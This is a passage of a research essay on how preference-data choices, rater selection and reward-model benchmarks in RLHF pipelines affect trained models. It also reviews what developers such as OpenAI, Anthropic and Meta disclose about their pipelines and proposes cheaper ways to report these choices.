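odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. One Llama-based model in the 2025 study scored "Freedom" at 3.27 and "Love" at 2.67. With β = 0.5, that gap would multiply the odds of "Freedom" by about 3.3. With β = 0.05, it would multiply them by more than 100,000, although real training usually stops well short of the optimum. The agency and communion results use ranks, which discard the size of the gaps, so they cannot predict how far a policy would move.

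The policy's starting model also matters. A policy built on Llama already leans towards "freedom". A Llama-based reward model would push it further that way, while a Gemma-based one might push it back.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then described situations to the resulting policies, such as a friend asking about a cake that deserved two stars out of five, and had them choose among eight replies. From the choices, they estimated how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind and managing how it came across.

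The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Throughout training, Qwen-based policies gave more weight to information, while Llama-based policies gave more to the impression they made. The base model affected these weights more than the dataset did.

Murthy and colleagues found a partial exception when they estimated the balance between informing and pleasing that a policy tries to project, where 1 means all information. With DPO, the Qwen-based policies ended close to 1 and the Llama-based ones lower, but with PPO all four ended near 0.7. Every PPO run used the same reward model, whereas in DPO each policy supplies its own implicit reward. The shared reward model may have made the policies converge, but DPO and PPO also differ in other ways.

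The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* used reward models trained from different starting models. The policy always started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks before PPO. The reward models below used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Reward model's accuracy score | Policy's score after PPO |
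|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.8 |

Policies from runs with the same listed settings differed by at most 1.3 points. Changing the reward model's starting point changed the results by 3.1 to 5.9 points, and the more accurate reward models produced the worse policies. Both starting models derive from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so this effect comes from the tuning after pretraining. An analyst's choice of training stage can therefore matter even within one model family.

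These scores measure performance on benchmark tasks, not agency or communion. Researchers could test for agency and communion by retraining the Oxford team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with several seeds, using each one to select the best of 16 answers that the same policy gives to each open-ended question, and comparing the selected answers.

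## What published pipelines disclose, and which reported results have been rechecked

The training experiments varied these choices on purpose. Developers of widely used models had to make them too, and outsiders can judge the effect only if the developers report what they chose.

### What developers say they did

The early reports are the fullest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI's labelling tool encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but the team dropped the ties before training the reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of six model series from five companies, reports that in 2022 Anthropic also left out ties, along with the weakest grade of preference, and weighted all the other comparisons equally.

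Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed which preference pairs it kept for training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a forced choice with four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta kept pairs in all four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same kind of scale, but Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades.

| Model or dataset | Ties and weak preferences | Disagreement between raters | Who the raters were | Weight of each comparison |
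|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ties encouraged, then dropped | Agreement reported (72.6%) | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Averaged within each prompt |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Ties and weakest preferences dropped | No filtering of raters by agreement | US crowdworkers, chosen mainly for being prolific | Equal |
| Llama 2 (2023) | No tie option; weak preferences kept | Not stated | Not stated for preference raters | Wider gap required for stronger preferences |
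| Llama 3 (2024) | Bottom two of four grades dropped | Not stated | Not stated | No adjustment for strength |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | No tie option; averages that round to zero dropped | Closest three votes averaged; widely split pairs dropped | More than 6,400 people from two vendors | Larger for stronger preferences |
| GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, Qwen 3 (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | At most a mention of outside vendors | Not stated |

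The choice of which preference labels to keep also affects the accuracy a developer reports. Llama 2's helpfulness model agreed with 80.7% of the "significantly better" labels in Meta's own helpfulness test set, 67.5% of the "better" labels and 54.7% of the weakest ones, for an overall accuracy of 63.2%. If Meta had tested the model only on the top two grades, the ones it later kept for Llama 3, the accuracy would have been between 67.5% and 80.7%.

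Some disclosed choices overrule the raters. Meta excluded safety comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. This is defensible if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. But a reward model trained on the remaining pairs cannot learn when people would accept some risk for a more useful answer.

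Anthropic selected workers partly for how much they produced and then weighted every comparison equally, so those who produced the most had the most influence. OpenAI screened its raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. A separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did (77.3% against 72.6%). The two groups may have judged different material, but there is no sign that screening made raters agree more with one another.

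In more recent pipelines, language models do much of the rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a dataset of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated using both human supervision and language-model judges. Analysts then also have to choose the judge and its instructions. Llama 3's report includes a rare example of a rule for handling disagreement between AI raters. Meta selected fine-tuning examples using scores from a reward model and ratings from Llama. The two often conflicted, and Meta kept an example if either rated it highly. Requiring both would have produced a smaller set. Meta also found that a strict filter on coding examples initially worsened benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts.

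### Did reporting on annotators decline after 2022?

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that legitimate disagreement between raters is worth preserving for its own sake. Citing Chalkidis, they write that after 2022, developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting on annotator backgrounds or training practices".

The survey mostly supports them. Chalkidis graded each developer's documentation on ten questions, scoring each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only the OpenAI and Anthropic papers from 2022 gave raters' demographics. One exception to the 2022 date is Meta's 2023 description of a multi-step screening process, but that process applied to people who wrote example answers and may not have covered those who compared responses. In its documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says little more than that outside platforms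 engage and manage its data workers.

However, disclosure declined at only three of the five companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published detailed accounts and then stopped, whereas Google and Alibaba never published much. One person did the grading, and the survey leaves out several developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of the open OLMo models. Its last update was in September 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

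The early reporting was also less complete than it looks. The percentages in InstructGPT's demographic table are consistent with 18 or 19 respondents, about half of the labeling team. Chalkidis describes 53% of the raters as based in Southeast Asia, but the original table gives that figure for ethnicity. By nationality, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy as a cause of the decline but gives more weight to three others: developers now write mainly about reasoning and agents, they may have little new to say about human feedback, and they increasingly use feedback from AI. The research literature has a similar gap. Song observes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that much of it is organised around training objectives and often does not state explicitly how the data are constructed.

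Some open datasets now include more detail than they did at release. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, and NVIDIA later added the individual annotations. *Diverging Preferences* used these to study disagreement between raters, which would have been impossible with the averages alone.

### The same model and data, with different scores

Developers often cite a reward model's score on a public benchmark as evidence of its quality. RewardBench, the first widely used one, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often the model scores the better answer higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that it covers ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and others test judgments about when a model should refuse.

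The software behind RewardBench can also test a reward model on other datasets. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran it three times with the same reward model on the same 985 prompts from UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size. Batch size is the number of texts the computer processes at once, and it should not affect the scores. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

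The maintainers found several causes. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software pads the shorter ones, and how the model handles the padding can change its scores slightly. In at least one other model, a setting that shortened long texts also cut off the end marker, where the model computes its score. In the most extreme case, a model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, gave five identical texts in one batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74.

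| Setup for the user's model | Batch of 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's report | 42.9% | 47.6% | 48.0% | – | – |
| Maintainers, before fixes | 43.1% | – | – | 47.7% | – |
| After fixes to padding and shortening | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| After fixes, with the correct chat format | 45.2% | – | 46.0% | 45.6% | 46.1% |

The fixes reduced the range from about 5 percentage points to between 1 and 1.5. For comparison, the standard error from having only 985 prompts is about 1.6 points. The maintainers suggest that reward models with wider gaps between their scores for better and worse answers should be less sensitive to such noise. But a much more accurate model with an average gap of 2.6 still varied by 1.1 points after the fixes.

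Batch size adds background noise to results, as the random seed does, but it is not an analyst degree of freedom, because nobody could defend one value as a better measure of what people prefer. Interconnects describes an error of 1% to 3% as unavoidable in most results of this kind. That is as large as the effects of some analyst choices, such as the 1.5-point difference that *Diverging Preferences* reports between training on majority labels and training on every label.

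### What the benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* replaced the original pairs with 1,865 harder prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth domain uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin wider than the spread among the correct answers.

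The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, although the domains range from 102 to 495 prompts. That is a reasonable choice, but it can determine which model wins. In the comparison of base models, for example, the Qwen-based reward model led by half a point. If every prompt counted equally, the Llama-based model would lead 78.7 to 75.5, because it does better in the two large domains of safety and staying on topic.

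The benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness better for choosing among answers than for reinforcement learning. The benchmark's developers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on those tasks. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning with PPO, where the score separated only the weak ones from the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts.

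Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse performance after RLHF. These results are compatible because a correlation across 113 models of very different quality is weak evidence of how the best few rank. Best-of-16 selection also resembles the benchmark, since both depend only on ranking a fixed set of answers. Developers may also have tuned their models to the older test. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the two versions were less closely related for outside models than for models trained by its own team, and describes this as a possible sign of such tuning.

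### Claims tested under other conditions

Several published claims have had some kind of second test:

| Claim or working assumption | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's (85% of the time) | Raters who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test | Still a strong preference for InstructGPT |
| The InstructGPT reward model predicts its own raters' choices (72.4%) | Raters left out of training | 69.6% |
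| Requiring wider gaps for stronger preferences improves accuracy (Llama 2) | More data (Llama 3) | Gains shrank, and Meta dropped the requirement |
| Reward models overfit after one pass through the data (InstructGPT, Llama 2) | Newer base models and datasets (RewardBench 2) | Eight of the 18 best models had made two passes |
| A higher RewardBench score means a better reward model | Judged by the trained policy, among top models | Negative correlation |

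The InstructGPT result held up well with new raters and under different criteria. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. However, the new raters came from the same vendors as the old ones, and Ouyang and colleagues ran both tests themselves. They also report similar results when they started the reward model from different versions of GPT-3. This is an early check on the choice of starting model, though only within one model family.

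The evidence on training passes is weaker than it looks because the 18 models are the best runs for each combination of base model and data. If the number of passes made no difference and the team tried one and two equally often, about nine of the 18 would still have had two passes. The result is a good reason to doubt that a second pass always hurts, but not to expect it to help.

None of these tests changed the tie rule, the aggregation rule or the weighting of raters behind a released model. Outsiders rarely have the data to do so. Among the six model series that Chalkidis surveyed, only Anthropic's came with public preference data. That dataset lists just a chosen and a rejected response for each comparison, so nobody can use it to restore the missing ties or reweight the raters.

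Researchers can still filter such data and change the judge. PrefCleanBench did both, and its two measures often gave conflicting results on whether cleaning had helped. A published gain that rests on one judge therefore needs to be rechecked with a second, preferably along with a check on whether the winning answers were simply longer. Ali and colleagues varied the aggregation rule, but on ratings they had collected themselves, so their results don't show how a different rule would have changed a commercial model.

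### What developers could report, and what it would cost

Xu and colleagues call on developers to release each rater's label instead of one combined label. Individual labels would also distinguish real disagreement from shared indifference, where several people choose a tie. But collecting several votes per pair means covering fewer pairs. A budget of 100,000 judgments covers 100,000 pairs with one vote each but only 20,000 with five. Meta faced a similar trade-off with Llama 2 and chose simple two-way comparisons to cover more varied prompts. Developers could instead collect four extra votes on a random 2,000 of the 100,000 pairs. This would add 8% to the number of judgments and show how often raters disagree and how many labels each aggregation rule would change.

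Privacy is a serious objection to publishing each rater's votes when the pool of raters is small. Judging by the percentages, seven of the ten nationalities in InstructGPT's survey had only one respondent each, so a public record that linked votes to nationality would identify those people to anyone who knew the team. Random identifiers without demographics would reduce that risk and still let outsiders weight raters equally or measure their consistency. Weighting by demographic group would require either broad categories or an analysis run internally by the developer.

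**Repeated items.** Developers could show raters some pairs a second time, days later and with the answers in the opposite order. With 2,000 repeats, a team could estimate an overall inconsistency rate of 20% with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Estimates for individual raters would be much less precise. Among 40 raters, each would have 50 repeats and a standard error of nearly six points. Among 6,400, most would have no repeats, so the team could not use them to justify removing particular people.

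A team could record its rules for ties, exclusions and combining votes before it sees the labels. Projects change as they go, which can make it hard to set all the rules at the start. OpenAI revised its instructions to raters during the InstructGPT project, and Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches. Teams could instead write a short plan for each batch and log any departures from it. A company worried about competitors could timestamp the plan privately and publish it with the model.

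Training a reward model for every combination of analyst choices takes a lot of compute, but a small multiverse analysis with two options for each of three choices needs only eight specifications, or 24 reward models with three seeds each. Some developers already train many of the models they would need. Meta averaged Llama 3 models from experiments with different versions of the data or different settings, including at the reward-model stage. Reporting how much those reward models differed before averaging would need little extra training. Training a policy with each one would take far more compute, so a team could limit this to the few that differ most.

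Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold prompts and responses than votes or processing rules. Prompts and responses are expensive to collect and useful to competitors. Votes without the text are worth much less to a competitor, but they are enough to calculate tie rates, disagreement and the share of labels that a processing rule changes. The rules reveal very little. For example, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "Ties were dropped" to disclose how they handled ties.
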